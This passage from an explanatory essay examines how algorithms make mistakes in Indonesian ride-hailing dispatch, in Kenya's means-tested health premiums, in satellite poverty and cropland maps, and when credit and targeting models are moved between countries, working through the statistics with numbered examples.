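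Fake orders can also hurt honest drivers. SCMP's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* describes a scooter driver who was asked to deliver a locomotive and cancelled at once. At the time, Go-Jek's motorcycle drivers had to complete at least 60% of their bookings to get the maximum bonus, while Grab's drivers had to keep cancellations below 10%. If the companies counted bogus bookings, a Go-Jek driver with fifteen bookings could cancel six and still qualify, but a Grab driver with ten could not cancel any without breaking the limit. Automatic acceptance makes this worse because it may commit drivers to an order before they read it.

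| Practice | Effect on the company's records | Gojek's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting which malls charge for parking | More accurate | Pays drivers for reports |
| Accepting orders automatically | Quicker replies, but less evidence of what drivers want | Built it into the official app |
| Reporting a false location | Wrong positions and travel times | Suspends accounts; in 2019 promised to prosecute |
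| Placing fake orders for bonuses | Customers and journeys that never existed | Promised to prosecute |

Drivers' parking reports are the best example of repair. Drivers often had to pay for parking when they collected food. After they campaigned, Gojek passed the fee on to customers at selected places and began paying drivers for information about which malls charge and how much. Using an unmapped alley is also repair, and telling the company about it would improve the map for everyone. Drivers may start giving false locations in response to a bad rule, but this leaves the next driver with worse data.

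### Jakarta in 2026

During Ramadan in March 2026, customers in Jakarta complained of waiting hours for a driver. Hanung (2026), in *'Ojol' shortage in Jakarta exposes gaps in ride-hailing sector*, links the shortage to fare cuts, after which many drivers became choosier about orders. One driver, Reni Sondari, said her income from medium and long trips could fall by nearly half and some orders barely covered fuel.

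A dispatch system can predict travel times perfectly and still fail if drivers often refuse orders. If each nearby driver accepts an order with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the probability of acceptance is 0.2, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The company can respond by paying drivers more or by penalizing refusals. 1619 Education describes a Jakarta car driver, Firman, whose account was often suspended because he rejected fares he considered too low. He needed 250,000 rupiah a day and usually accepted only orders above 50,000.

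Octavia reports that one company has introduced paid subscriptions for drivers and that its dispatch algorithm gives subscribers priority, leaving others with fewer or less efficient orders. Sakti (2026), in *The early signs of platform power in our ride-hailing economy*, attributes the same claim to drivers posting online and says it is hard to verify from outside. Sakti's caution seems right about the effect on other drivers, especially as Ramadan, traffic and bad weather could also explain a shortage.

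If subscribers do get priority, customers may wait longer. Suppose the matching rule subtracts three minutes from a subscriber's estimated arrival. A subscriber six minutes away would then get the order over a non-subscriber four minutes away, and the customer would wait two extra minutes. Researchers could test whether subscribers get priority by placing pairs of volunteer drivers side by side, one with a subscription and one without, and comparing their orders over several weeks. They would have to match the drivers' ratings and work histories, which might also affect who gets an order.

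The government has focused on drivers' pay. In June, Antara News' *Indonesia to enforce 8 percent ride-hailing fee cap from July 1* (2026) reported that the transport minister had confirmed a cap on the companies' commission. Presidential Regulation 27/2026, launched on 8 October, puts the transport ministry in charge of enforcing it, according to Antara News' *Indonesia launches regulation on online motorcycle taxi services* (2026). President Prabowo has said that drivers' share of revenue rises from 80% to 92%. If fares stay the same, drivers would earn 15% more per trip, but a fare cut of just over 13% would cancel out the gain, and a separate subscription fee would reduce it. The cap also makes fake trips cheaper. In the earlier calculation, commission on 30 fake trips falls from 60,000 rupiah to 24,000, so any company still paying that kind of bonus would need better checks.

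Drivers remain "partners" under the regulation, according to Metro TV's *Perpres Ojol Terbit, Biaya Platform Maksimal 8%* (2026). The ministries still have to write the detailed rules, including those on delivery fees, and aim to publish them by 31 December. *Idiec Minta Aturan Turunan Perpres Ojol Jamin Pendapatan Pengemudi* (Untari, 2026) reports that Tesar Sandikapura, chair of the Indonesia Digital and Economic Institute, wants companies to explain the main principles their algorithms use to distribute orders, award incentives and deactivate accounts, without having to publish their code. The institute also wants drivers who lose their accounts to get a clear reason, a way to appeal and a review by a human.

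The most useful explanation of a dispatch error would show, for a single order, where the app placed the driver, how long it estimated the trip would take, and whether anything besides time affected the choice of driver. Drivers could then point out an alley missing from the map, which they can't do if they see only that someone else got the job.

### Delivery companies that closed in Africa

African freight and shop-supply companies face a related problem. Shop-supply companies sell stock to small shops, so they have to forecast orders, load vans and plan routes. Several such businesses have closed or shrunk. The Kenyan delivery company Sendy shut down in 2023, and Copia Global, which took orders through local shopkeepers in Kenya, went into administration in 2024.

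Bankruptcy alone doesn't show that a delivery company's model failed. Suppose a van costs 9,000 shillings a day to run and the company earns an 8% margin, or 400 shillings, on each 5,000-shilling order. It needs 23 deliveries a day to cover that cost. If it plans 25 and manages only 18 because the map is wrong, routing is at least part of the problem. If it plans 18 and completes them all, its forecasts and routes may be excellent, but it still loses 1,800 shillings per van each day. With 3,000-shilling orders at the same margin, the van would need 38 deliveries a day to break even.

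Rising fuel prices, unpaid credit or a loss of investor funding can also close a company whose vans arrive on time. To blame the software, an investigator would need to compare the company's forecasts with shops' actual orders, and its planned journey times with the real ones.

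## What goes wrong when an algorithm estimates income that nobody records?

Outsiders can rarely compare a delivery company's forecasts with what happened or examine a lender's scorecard, but journalists were able to check the formula Kenya uses to set health premiums. The government estimates what a household can afford from its home and possessions, much as a lender does from phone records. Its formula comes from a survey that also measured what each household consumed, so the journalists who rebuilt the formula could compare its estimates with something close to the truth. They also avoided the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for people who were approved.

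### How a proxy means test works

The method dates from the mid-1990s, when Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalise it for countries where few households had income or tax records. Interviewers first record the consumption of a sample of households, meaning the value of all the goods and services they use. Statisticians then fit a regression that predicts consumption from facts that are easier to check, such as the roof material or the number of rooms. Officials ask all other households only about those facts and use the regression to estimate their consumption.

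Researchers usually prefer to measure consumption rather than income because people report what they spend more accurately than what they earn. But when the estimate is used to charge a farmer a premium, consumption has a drawback because it includes the maize her family grows and eats, which she can't use to pay.

Governments have mostly used proxy means tests to decide who gets help. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for Australia's aid agency that found exclusion errors of 44% to 71% in four countries. In such programmes, an error matters only if it puts a household on the wrong side of the cutoff. Kenya instead multiplies estimated income by a fixed rate, so almost any error changes somebody's bill.

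### Kenya's formula

The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced Kenya's old health insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, in October 2024. The health minister had set the rules for premiums in *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024*, which the Kenya Gazette published that March. Households without a salary pay 2.75% of their estimated income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. The estimate comes from

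log(income per person) = *a* + *b* · *X* + *c* · *Z* + error,

where *X* stands for facts about the household, *Z* for facts about its members, and *a*, *b* and *c* for weights that differ between urban and rural areas. The regulations list neither the facts nor the weights. SHA later disclosed the 43 variables, after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to answer the journalists' request, but it kept the weights to itself. It also confirmed that the model had learned from a 2021 household survey of about 17,000 households. Although the regulations refer to income, the survey figure that the model predicts is consumption.

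Because the formula works in logarithms, each answer multiplies the estimate. If owning a radio had a weight of 0.10, it would multiply any household's estimate by e^0.10, raising it by about 10.5%.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) converts the weights into shillings for an illustrative family of four in rural Murang'a. A phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated monthly income and a radio adds 1,234, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. Some adjustments look odd, such as a concrete floor subtracting 2,338 shillings and mud walls adding 126. A regression weight describes how consumption varies with one feature among households alike in all the others, so it needn't match common sense, which makes the result hard to explain to the family.

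Their estimate comes to 18,500 shillings, but their actual income is 11,000. They would pay 509 shillings a month instead of 303. (The article describes 18,500 as the starting point too, but the adjustments it lists add up to 7,710, so the starting point was probably about 10,800.)

### Rebuilding the model

Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian obtained the survey and split its households into urban and rural groups. They fitted an ordinary least squares regression to 80% of each group, choosing the weights that minimized the squared errors, and tested it on the other 20%.

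The model's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for, was 0.66 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones, which is typical of proxy means tests elsewhere. The model overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and got 16% about right. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the wealthiest. It placed 39% of the households in the poorest 40% above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter above that quarter.

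The error was worst for poor people who resemble better-off ones. The model was more likely to misclassify poor households as non-poor if they had electricity, lived in a richer county or had a head who had finished secondary school. One young woman in Meru County works as a farmhand, usually walks four kilometres to her job and eats less than she would like. She has electricity and finished high school, and the model estimated her income at nearly twice its true level.

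The replication has limits. The journalists had to estimate the weights, and SHA may clean the data or adjust the predictions in ways it hasn't disclosed. They tested the model on survey households, whereas real applicants fill in an online form and may make mistakes or deliberately skew their answers. SHA says it tries to take some answers from government databases to prevent this. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

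Lighthouse Reports also point out that their R² values resemble those in a working paper based on the same survey. The paper is presumably *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), since David Khaoya helped develop the government's tool. The paper used lasso, a type of regression that drops weak features, and reported a lower exclusion error of 25.9% for the poorest 40%. But its publisher withdrew it in May 2026 at the authors' request, so neither the similar R² values nor the lower error should be treated as strong evidence.

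### Why poor households look richer than they are

Some of the overcharging follows from the mathematics of regression. Write *y* for a household's true log consumption, *ŷ* for the prediction and *m* for their shared average. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, because otherwise a change in the weights would reduce the errors further. The covariance of *ŷ* and *y* is therefore equal to the variance of *ŷ*. R² is the variance of *ŷ* divided by the variance of *y*, so the line that best describes how predictions rise with true consumption has a slope of

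Cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / Var(*y*) = Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*) = R².

The average prediction for households with true value *y* is then

*m* + R² × (*y* − *m*).

This is exact if the average prediction rises linearly with true consumption, as it does when the two have a joint normal distribution. Otherwise it is the best linear approximation.

A rural household whose log consumption is 1.0 below the average consumes about 37% as much as a typical household. With an R² of 0.46, the formula will on average place such a household only 0.46 below. That is 0.54 too high in logs, which makes the estimate e^0.54, or about 1.7 times the true figure. For a household 1.0 above the average, the estimate will be too low by the same factor.

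Two families who give the same answers get the same income estimate, even if one has just lost its harvest. The estimate is an average for everyone who gave those answers, and a family is often among the poorest because of something the form doesn't ask about.

The same normal distribution gives the exclusion error to expect for the poorest 40%.

| R² | Average estimate for a household 1.0 below the mean | Expected exclusion error, poorest 40% |
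|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (rural model) | 1.7 times too high | 37% |
| 0.66 (urban model) | 1.4 times too high | 27% |
| 0.90 (hypothetical) | 1.1 times too high | 13% |

The published 39% is close to the rural figure, so the error can occur without a programming mistake or deliberate bias. Even a model with an R² of 0.90, far higher than this one's, would misclassify about one poor household in eight.

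An ordinary accuracy check could miss this bias, because the average true log consumption of households with the same estimate matches that estimate. If an official checked everyone assessed at 15,000 shillings, the assessments would be about right on average, because poorer households would balance richer ones. The bias appears only when someone groups households by their true consumption, which SHA can't do for people whose income nobody has measured.

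Officials could remove the average overcharge by stretching the predictions, dividing each one's distance from the mean by R². But this would increase the mean squared error for individual families by a factor of 1/R², or about 2.2 for the rural model. Reducing both kinds of error requires more information about each household.

The model made these errors on held-out households from the same survey it was trained on, so the cause is a weak model rather than distribution shift. This test can't detect problems caused by the survey's age, because the held-out data is just as old.

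Some of the apparent bias may come from the survey. A household that forgot some purchases, or happened to buy little during the survey period, will look poorer than it is, and the model will seem to overestimate its consumption. If 15% of the variation in recorded log consumption were random noise from such errors, the slope against *true* consumption would be 0.46/0.85, or 0.54. The average estimate for the rural household would then be about 1.6 times too high instead of 1.7, which would still be a large overcharge.

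A health insurer that overestimates poor people's incomes charges them too much, and any lender that predicts income by regression will make the same mistake and let them borrow too much. Suppose Akinyi's lender caps monthly repayments at 20% of estimated income, its model has an R² of 0.46, and the typical applicant earns 20,000 shillings. For someone who really earns 10,000, the typical estimate is 14,500. The cap is then 2,900 shillings, or 29% of that person's actual income.

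### Which error to accept

Khaoya worked on the early design as a health economist for Palladium, a consultancy advising the health ministry. He told Africa Uncensored that the designers knew they couldn't assess everyone correctly, and that the government chose to favour accuracy for the rich over accuracy for the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal.

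This choice is hard to find in the model that SHA disclosed. Ordinary least squares pulls predictions for the poorest and richest households towards the middle, and the replica undercharges most of the wealthiest households. Either SHA adjusts the predictions afterwards or the formula never included the plan. If SHA raises the predictions, the real system overcharges the poor by even more than the replica does. An engineer who helped build the model also told the journalists that the government had asked whether the model could be made to bring in more money.

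Khaoya's argument depends on appeals working. SHA says anyone can request a review and get a prompt response, and that it is simplifying the process. Florence Atieno, who lives in the poor Nairobi neighbourhood of Huruma and struggled to pay while pregnant, used the automated appeal line. According to Lighthouse Reports, the line rejected her appeal without giving a reason. One case can't show how often appeals succeed, but SHA could publish the success rate.

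### The warning before launch

SHA had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model before the launch. In a report the journalists obtained, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and said it was highly likely to miscalculate their contributions unless SHA found newer training data.

IDinsight said the survey data were out of date because Kenya had been through several economic shocks since the interviews. It also said the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty. Lighthouse Reports describes the same survey as representative. If IDinsight is right, the replication probably understates the problem, because a test on survey households provides little evidence about places the survey hardly reached.

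No newer national data existed, so the consultants proposed a different model. One logistic regression would sort households into low, middle and high income, and further regressions would place each household in a narrower band. Fixed rules would then override some results. For example, any household whose head was retired, a housewife or not working would go into the band for 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. That rule might help a poor widow, but it would also give a retired executive a low premium.

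IDinsight expected a slight overall gain, with "a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households". It did not guarantee that the model would be better at launch, and said it could not give accuracy figures without current national data.

When the journalists rebuilt this version and tested it on households from the 2021 survey, it put 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original regression. Some households that should have paid 300 shillings would have paid 800 or more. One possible reason is that the second step can't correct a mistake in the first. Once the model has labelled a poor household as middle-income, it can choose only among middle-income bands.

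The two results don't necessarily conflict. IDinsight had collected its own data, while the journalists used the older survey, so their test can't show how the new version would have performed in Kenya in 2024. It does show that the redesign gets no more information from the old data. IDinsight told the journalists, in a reply quoted in The Elephant, that it had supplied recommendations and new data to reduce the risk of overcharging, and that continuously improving the model was outside its contract.

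It is also unclear whether SHA ever used the redesign. IDinsight reports that it delivered the code by the end of September 2024, but in November 2025 SHA described the original regression as the model in use.

### Was the flat fee fairer?

SHA defended the system in a statement on 6 May 2026, arguing that the old insurer had charged poor people a larger share of their income. In an example from People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5%, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%.

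SHA's example compares two different groups, employees and self-employed people. The contribution table in the Kenya Gazette's *The National Health Insurance Fund (Standard and Special Contributions) Regulations* (2015) lists 1,700 shillings as the top rate for employees. Self-employed people paid 500 whatever they earned, so a trader earning a million a month would have paid 0.05%. The example therefore understates how uneven the old fee was among informal workers.

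The fairest comparison is between the flat fee and what the formula actually charges. Suppose the typical rural household has 20,000 shillings a month and all households are the same size. The last column below applies the regression result with an R² of 0.46.

| True monthly income | Old flat fee | Premium if the estimate were correct | Premium on the typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 300 (6%) | 300 (6%) |
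| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 300 (3%) | 400 (4%) |
| 20,000 | 500 (2.5%) | 550 (2.75%) | 550 (2.75%) |
| 40,000 | 500 (1.3%) | 1,100 (2.75%) | 760 (1.9%) |
| 100,000 | 500 (0.5%) | 2,750 (2.75%) | 1,150 (1.2%) |

SHA is right that poor households typically pay less than the old fee, even when the formula overestimates their income. In this example, households earning up to about 16,000 shillings pay less, and even the overcharged Murang'a family would pay only nine shillings more than before. But the law sets a single rate of 2.75%, while the share of income that households actually pay falls from 6% at the bottom of the table to 1.2% at the top. The 300-shilling minimum causes part of this, since any household with less than 10,909 shillings would pay more than 2.75% even if the estimate were perfect.

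The table shows typical estimates, but individual ones vary widely. One person complained on social media that their bill had gone from 500 shillings to 1,030. The old fee was voluntary for informal workers. By 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover, mostly people in formal jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). Most poor households had been paying nothing and were now charged at least 300 shillings a month.

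In the same statement, SHA said it assessed 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less. Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, gives the breakdown: 45% at 300 to 500 shillings, 47% at 501 to 850, 7.1% at 1,001 to 3,499 and 0.4% above 3,500. (The bands skip 851 to 1,000, which may be where the missing 0.5% belongs.)

These figures describe the model's predictions and don't measure their accuracy. A family that should pay 300 shillings but gets a bill for 800 is still one of the 92%. A model that estimates everyone's income too close to the average will also produce few high premiums, even for people who could afford them. Only 45% of households are in the lowest band, so more than half face a higher charge than the old 500 shillings.

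Critics can overstate the burden as well. A community health volunteer named Grace, who registers people in Embakasi, a poor part of Nairobi, told Africa Uncensored that most of them get a premium of 650 shillings. The article says this can be 10% or more of income for people below the poverty line. That is about right for someone living alone, since 650 is 9% of the urban line of 7,193 shillings a month. But the model uses consumption per person, and the line is presumably per person too, so a family of four exactly at the line would have about 28,800 shillings a month, and 650 would be 2.3% of that.

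Under the regulations, informal households pay for a whole year at once, which can hurt them as much as the amount. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, needed surgery on a badly broken leg when she registered. The Elephant reports that the hospital asked for 7,800 shillings, or 650 a month for twelve months. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and waited a week for the operation. SHA offers an instalment plan, and the regulations also provide for loans to cover premiums.

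The government is supposed to pay the poorest households' premiums. But the regulations use the same means test to identify these households, so if the test overestimates a household's income, the household can lose the subsidy as well as get a higher bill. SHA says it also draws on records from the government's social protection department.

Older ways of choosing whom to subsidise also had serious errors. Maritim and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of a programme launched in 2014, in which about 65% of beneficiaries came from the wealthiest groups. They also interviewed 23 officials and others involved in an earlier Kenyan subsidy, who worried that SHA's test would exclude poor households and miss what local people mean by poverty. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the formula with any alternative, so its findings can't show that another method would do better.

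The means test was still in use in November 2026, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). President Ruto had announced plans in July to drop a similar test for university funding, and allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator urged him to do the same for health insurance.

By the end of March 2026, SHA had registered 12.6 million main members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector, but only 4.78 million people were actively contributing. If every formal-sector member was paying, only about 580,000 informal members were, or fewer than one in twenty. Unaffordable premiums are an obvious explanation, but healthy people may also decline to pay for cover they don't expect to need. Few informal workers joined when the fee was 500 shillings for everyone.

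## Can a model trained in one place be used in another?

Kenya's means test was at least built on data from Kenyan households. Many countries have no recent survey to build one on. Koh and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found most African countries went at least four years between national surveys of consumption or assets, and seven had gaps of over a decade or had never held one. Similarly, a lender entering a new country has no repayment records there. Developers therefore often train a model where such data exist and use it where they don't.

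Reusing a scoring method in a new country is much safer than reusing a trained model. Kanziga and colleagues call Björkegren and Grissen's way of scoring South American phone customers "directly portable" to East Africa. That is reasonable if a Kenyan lender computes the same features from Kenyan call records and fits new weights to Kenyan loans. Keeping the South American weights is riskier, because calling habits may relate to repayment differently in Kenya. However, a lender with no Kenyan loans can't fit new weights.

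### Wealth from satellite images

PovertyMap, one of the ten datasets in the WILDS collection, tests how well a model trained in some countries works in others. It contains satellite images of 19,669 places in 23 African countries, taken between 2009 and 2016. Each image covers a square nearly seven kilometres wide and includes a measure of brightness at night. The label is a survey-based index of the assets that households there own.

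Koh and colleagues trained a neural network on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries and tested it on four or five others. They did this five times, holding out different countries each time. They trained a second network on the same number of images from all the countries. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual wealth in the test countries, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

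| Source of the training images | All places | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries only | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| All countries, including the test countries | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The second row shows that the test countries are not simply harder to map. The benchmark's official score, which uses the lower of the urban and rural correlations in each round, falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when the model is used in countries it was not trained on.

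The drop from 0.83 to 0.78 looks harmless, but the overall score mostly reflects the difference between towns and villages. Suppose half of all places are towns, wealth varies equally within towns and within villages, and the average town is two standard deviations richer than the average village. If a model always tells the two apart and its estimates have a correlation of *w* with wealth within each group, its overall correlation is at best

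√((1 + *w*²) / 2).

A model that can't rank villages at all (*w* = 0) still scores 0.71. The score rises to 0.78 at *w* = 0.46 and 0.82 at *w* = 0.60, very close to the published figures. An aid programme choosing among villages needs the rural score. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in rural wealth that the predictions account for, which is 36% with local training images and 21% without.

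Some of that gap comes from how Koh and colleagues divided the data. Images of neighbouring places can overlap, so a network trained on images from the test countries may partly memorise the area around a test village. They mention this when explaining why they found a larger drop than the study that first assembled the data. Local labels do offer this advantage in practice, but only if somebody has surveyed a place nearby.

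Researchers have used metal roofs to identify richer households in Kenya and Uganda, where poorer ones have thatch. Koh and colleagues point out that a metal roof could be a sign of poverty in another country, which would be an example of concept shift. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from changes like this and how much from unfamiliar landscapes.

The researchers also tried three training methods designed to cope with such shifts. CORAL pushes the network towards internal features with the same average and spread in every training country. IRM favours features for which the same prediction rule works best in every training country. Group DRO concentrates on whichever training country has the largest errors. None of them improved on ordinary training, which scored 0.45 on the official measure, compared with 0.44 for CORAL, 0.43 for IRM and 0.39 for Group DRO. The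 three methods don't give the network any information about the new country.

These results date from 2021 and come from a network that is small by today's standards. Many developers now start from satellite foundation models, large networks that first learn from huge numbers of unlabelled images and then need fewer labels for a particular task. These models may well do better than 0.46 in unfamiliar villages. But even a network that recognises metal roofs perfectly still needs labels to learn how roofs relate to wealth in a country that nobody has surveyed. Newer models therefore need the same test, with whole countries held out and a separate score for rural places.

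### Eleven maps of the same fields

Crop-monitoring systems use cropland maps to decide which satellite readings to include. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven public maps in eight countries. In every country, the land that all eleven maps classified as cropland made up less than 0.5% of the area.

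That figure makes the maps look worse than they are. If each map found 65% of the cropland and their errors were independent, all eleven would identify only 0.9% of it (0.65¹¹). The maps also use different definitions of cropland, and only some include coffee and tea plantations. Still, for 24% of Rwanda, the maps split six to five on whether the land is cropland.

The researchers measured accuracy using 3,386 sample points. At least two trained people labelled each point from high-resolution satellite images taken across the growing season, without visiting the fields, and the team kept only the points on which all the labellers agreed. This probably removed the hardest cases, so the scores may overstate the maps' accuracy.

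The F1 score combines a map's precision (how much of its mapped cropland really is cropland) with its recall (how much of the real cropland it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Map | Pixel width | Area each model covers | Average F1 | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCover | 10 m | World | 0.65 | 0.43 (Kenya, Mali) | 0.82 (Rwanda) |
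| GLAD | 30 m | One-degree square | 0.65 | 0.33 (Mali) | 0.75 (Kenya, Togo) |
| Digital Earth Africa | 10 m | One of eight African zones | 0.63 | 0.43 (Uganda) | 0.85 (Rwanda) |
| Combination of four maps | 30 m | Mixed | 0.58 | 0.20 (Mali) | 0.77 (Tanzania) |
| GFSAD | 30 m | One of 74 farming zones | 0.58 | 0.15 (Mali) | 0.76 (Tanzania) |
| Copernicus | 100 m | Type of ecosystem | 0.55 | 0.18 (Mali) | 0.75 (Rwanda) |
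| ASAP | 1,000 m | Mixed | 0.52 | 0.21 (Mali) | 0.74 (Rwanda) |
| ESA CCI Africa | 20 m | Africa | 0.50 | 0.10 (Mali) | 0.67 (Malawi) |
| Esri | 10 m | World | 0.43 | 0.00 (Mali) | 0.75 (Zambia) |
| GlobCover | 300 m | One of 22 world zones | 0.37 | 0.07 (Mali) | 0.61 (Rwanda) |
| Dynamic World | 10 m | World | 0.34 | 0.12 (Mali) | 0.63 (Zambia) |

The same map can be good in one country and nearly useless in another. Esri's map labelled none of the Mali sample points as cropland, but its overall accuracy there was about 97%, because so little of Mali is farmed. (Only 10 of the 447 Mali points were cropland, so all the Mali scores are very uncertain.)

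Kerner and colleagues conclude that models trained for particular regions tend to beat models trained for the whole world. The table supports this only weakly. Two of the three global models are near the bottom, but the third, WorldCover, ties for first. The two weak ones also don't use data on how land changes over a season, which helps in recognising crops. WorldCover uses this data and takes geographical coordinates as inputs, so it can learn different rules for different places.

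Training a model on data from the region doesn't guarantee a useful map either. Digital Earth Africa's developers reported 90.3% accuracy for their cropland map of eastern Africa, and Kerner and colleagues found it 91% accurate in Kenya. But only 43% of the land it marked as cropland in Kenya was cropland. If a drought made crops 30% less green but didn't affect the surrounding bush, which had been equally green, average greenness across the mapped cropland would fall by only 13%. A monitoring system could then mistake a serious drought for a mild one.

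### A credit model crosses a border

A lender expanding abroad doesn't know who will repay, and it doesn't know who will apply. Speakman, in *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, describes a method for this situation. The usual correction for covariate shift gives each past borrower with features *x* a weight of

*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*),

where *p* is how common those features are among past borrowers and *q* is how common they are among the people the model will score. In the new country *q* is unknown, because there are phone customers but no borrowers yet. Speakman's method uses phone customers in both countries and borrowers in the old one to estimate what the new borrowers will be like.

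One simple way to forecast defaults in a new country is to assume that people with the same features are as likely to apply for loans, and to repay them, as they were in the old one. Suppose 80% of phone customers in the old country have steady incomes, compared with 30% in the new one, and that 20% of customers with steady incomes and 40% of those with irregular incomes apply. Two-thirds of borrowers in the old country then have steady incomes, but only 18% in the new one will. If 5% of borrowers with steady incomes and 20% of those with irregular incomes default, the lender should expect its default rate to rise from 10% to 17%. The forecast will be wrong if people with the same features apply or repay at different rates in the two countries.

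Mwesigwa and colleagues report that Speakman's team launched a phone-based credit product in one East African country using data from another. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019), which Speakman co-wrote, gives accuracy figures for a transfer of this kind. The study used logistic regression to predict repayment from features such as airtime use and six months of mobile-money transfers. In the second country, a model trained there had an AUC of 0.658, compared with 0.642 for a model trained in the first country and 0.639 when the first country's training data was reweighted. On the Gini scale, the local model scored 0.32 and the unweighted model from the first country scored 0.28.

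The ranking transferred well, though even the local model was weak, and reweighting didn't improve it. The evidence is limited because the dataset was "modeled after" a real lender's data. If the modelling made the two countries more alike than they are, the transfer would look easier than it is.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not how many will default, so a lender using a good model trained elsewhere still needs local repayment records to reset its threshold.

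Unexpectedly, the borrowed model narrowed the largest gap in approval rates between groups defined by age and gender, from 14.5 percentage points with the local model to 8.1. The smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since actual repayment rates also differed between these groups, by up to 9.2 points.

### Togo's new surveys

In 2020, Togo's government needed to get emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic, but it had no register of households' living standards. Its programme, Novissi, began by paying informal workers around the capital, Lomé, about $10 every two weeks. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend it to rural areas, as they describe in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* (2021).

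The Novissi team first used a ready-made satellite map of wealth to choose the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. To choose people within those cantons, they trained a new model on local data. They surveyed a large sample of phone subscribers just before the expansion and trained the model to predict each person's living standard from records of calls, texts and other phone use.

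The rural programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The phone model missed 53% of the poorest 29%, while the government's other options would have missed 59% to 78%. Picking people at random would have missed 71%, so at least one of those options was worse than random selection.

Training on the survey made a large difference. The trained model had an AUC of 0.70 for finding the poorest people in these cantons, compared with 0.57 for a rule that needs no labels and pays whoever spends least on calls and texts. Aiken and colleagues didn't test a phone model from another country, so their results can't show how much worse one would have done.

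The 53% probably understates how many poor people the programme missed. The researchers measured it in a phone survey, which left out people without phones. They couldn't measure consumption by phone, so they used a proxy means test to decide who counted as poor. That test captured about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the phone model had been trained to predict it. The figure also leaves out poor people in cantons that the satellite map wrongly ranked as too rich. The weak rural scores in PovertyMap suggest this omission could matter, although averaging the map over a whole canton should cancel some errors.

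The researchers also simulated a national programme, using an in-person survey that did measure consumption. In that simulation, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest 29%. Simply paying farm workers, the poorest occupational group, would have missed slightly fewer, at 48%. The phone model's advantage was greater in rural areas, where people's jobs and locations reveal less about who is poorest.

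In the same simulation, the phone model made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a full, recent register of households. That implies those methods would have missed about 37% to 46% of the target group. The researchers fitted the best of them, a proxy means test, to the same survey they used to judge it, so one used in practice would do worse. Togo had no such register in 2020 and no time to build one during the pandemic, so it couldn't have used these methods.

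### How many local labels are enough?

The surveys used to train phone-based models can be fairly small. Blumenstock (2018) used interviews with 1,234 people in Afghanistan, though that isn't necessarily the minimum needed.

Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, tested whether choosing survey households strategically would improve a model more than choosing them at random. They took a 2018 survey of 4,595 Togolese households, set a quarter aside for testing and trained a model on growing batches of the rest. One strategy favoured households on which the decision trees in a random forest disagreed most, another favoured those the model was least sure were poor or not, and others favoured regions where the model did worst. Across 50 simulated runs of each, no strategy clearly beat random selection in accuracy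 or in fairness between regions. This is convenient for governments, because a random sample can also supply national statistics and an unbiased test of the model.

Soman and colleagues assumed that every label costs the same, which is reasonable for phone surveys but not for trips to remote villages. Few prices per label have been published, but a rough calculation shows how much they matter. Rural Novissi had about $4 million to give out. The phone model selected as many people as there were in the target group, the poorest 29%, so its 53% exclusion error means that 47% of the money went to that group. The best alternative would have given them 41%, or about $240,000 less.

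If a phone interview costs $10, 4,000 labels cost $40,000, which is easily worth it. If an in-person interview costs $100, they cost $400,000, and the survey makes sense only if other programmes can use it too. (Money paid to someone just above the cutoff isn't wasted, so the true benefit is smaller than $240,000.)

A lender can check a borrowed model with fewer labels. To measure a default rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs

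1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

loans made at random. On the terms Akinyi's lender offers, each would lose 1,200 shillings on average, so the whole test would cost about 295,000 shillings.

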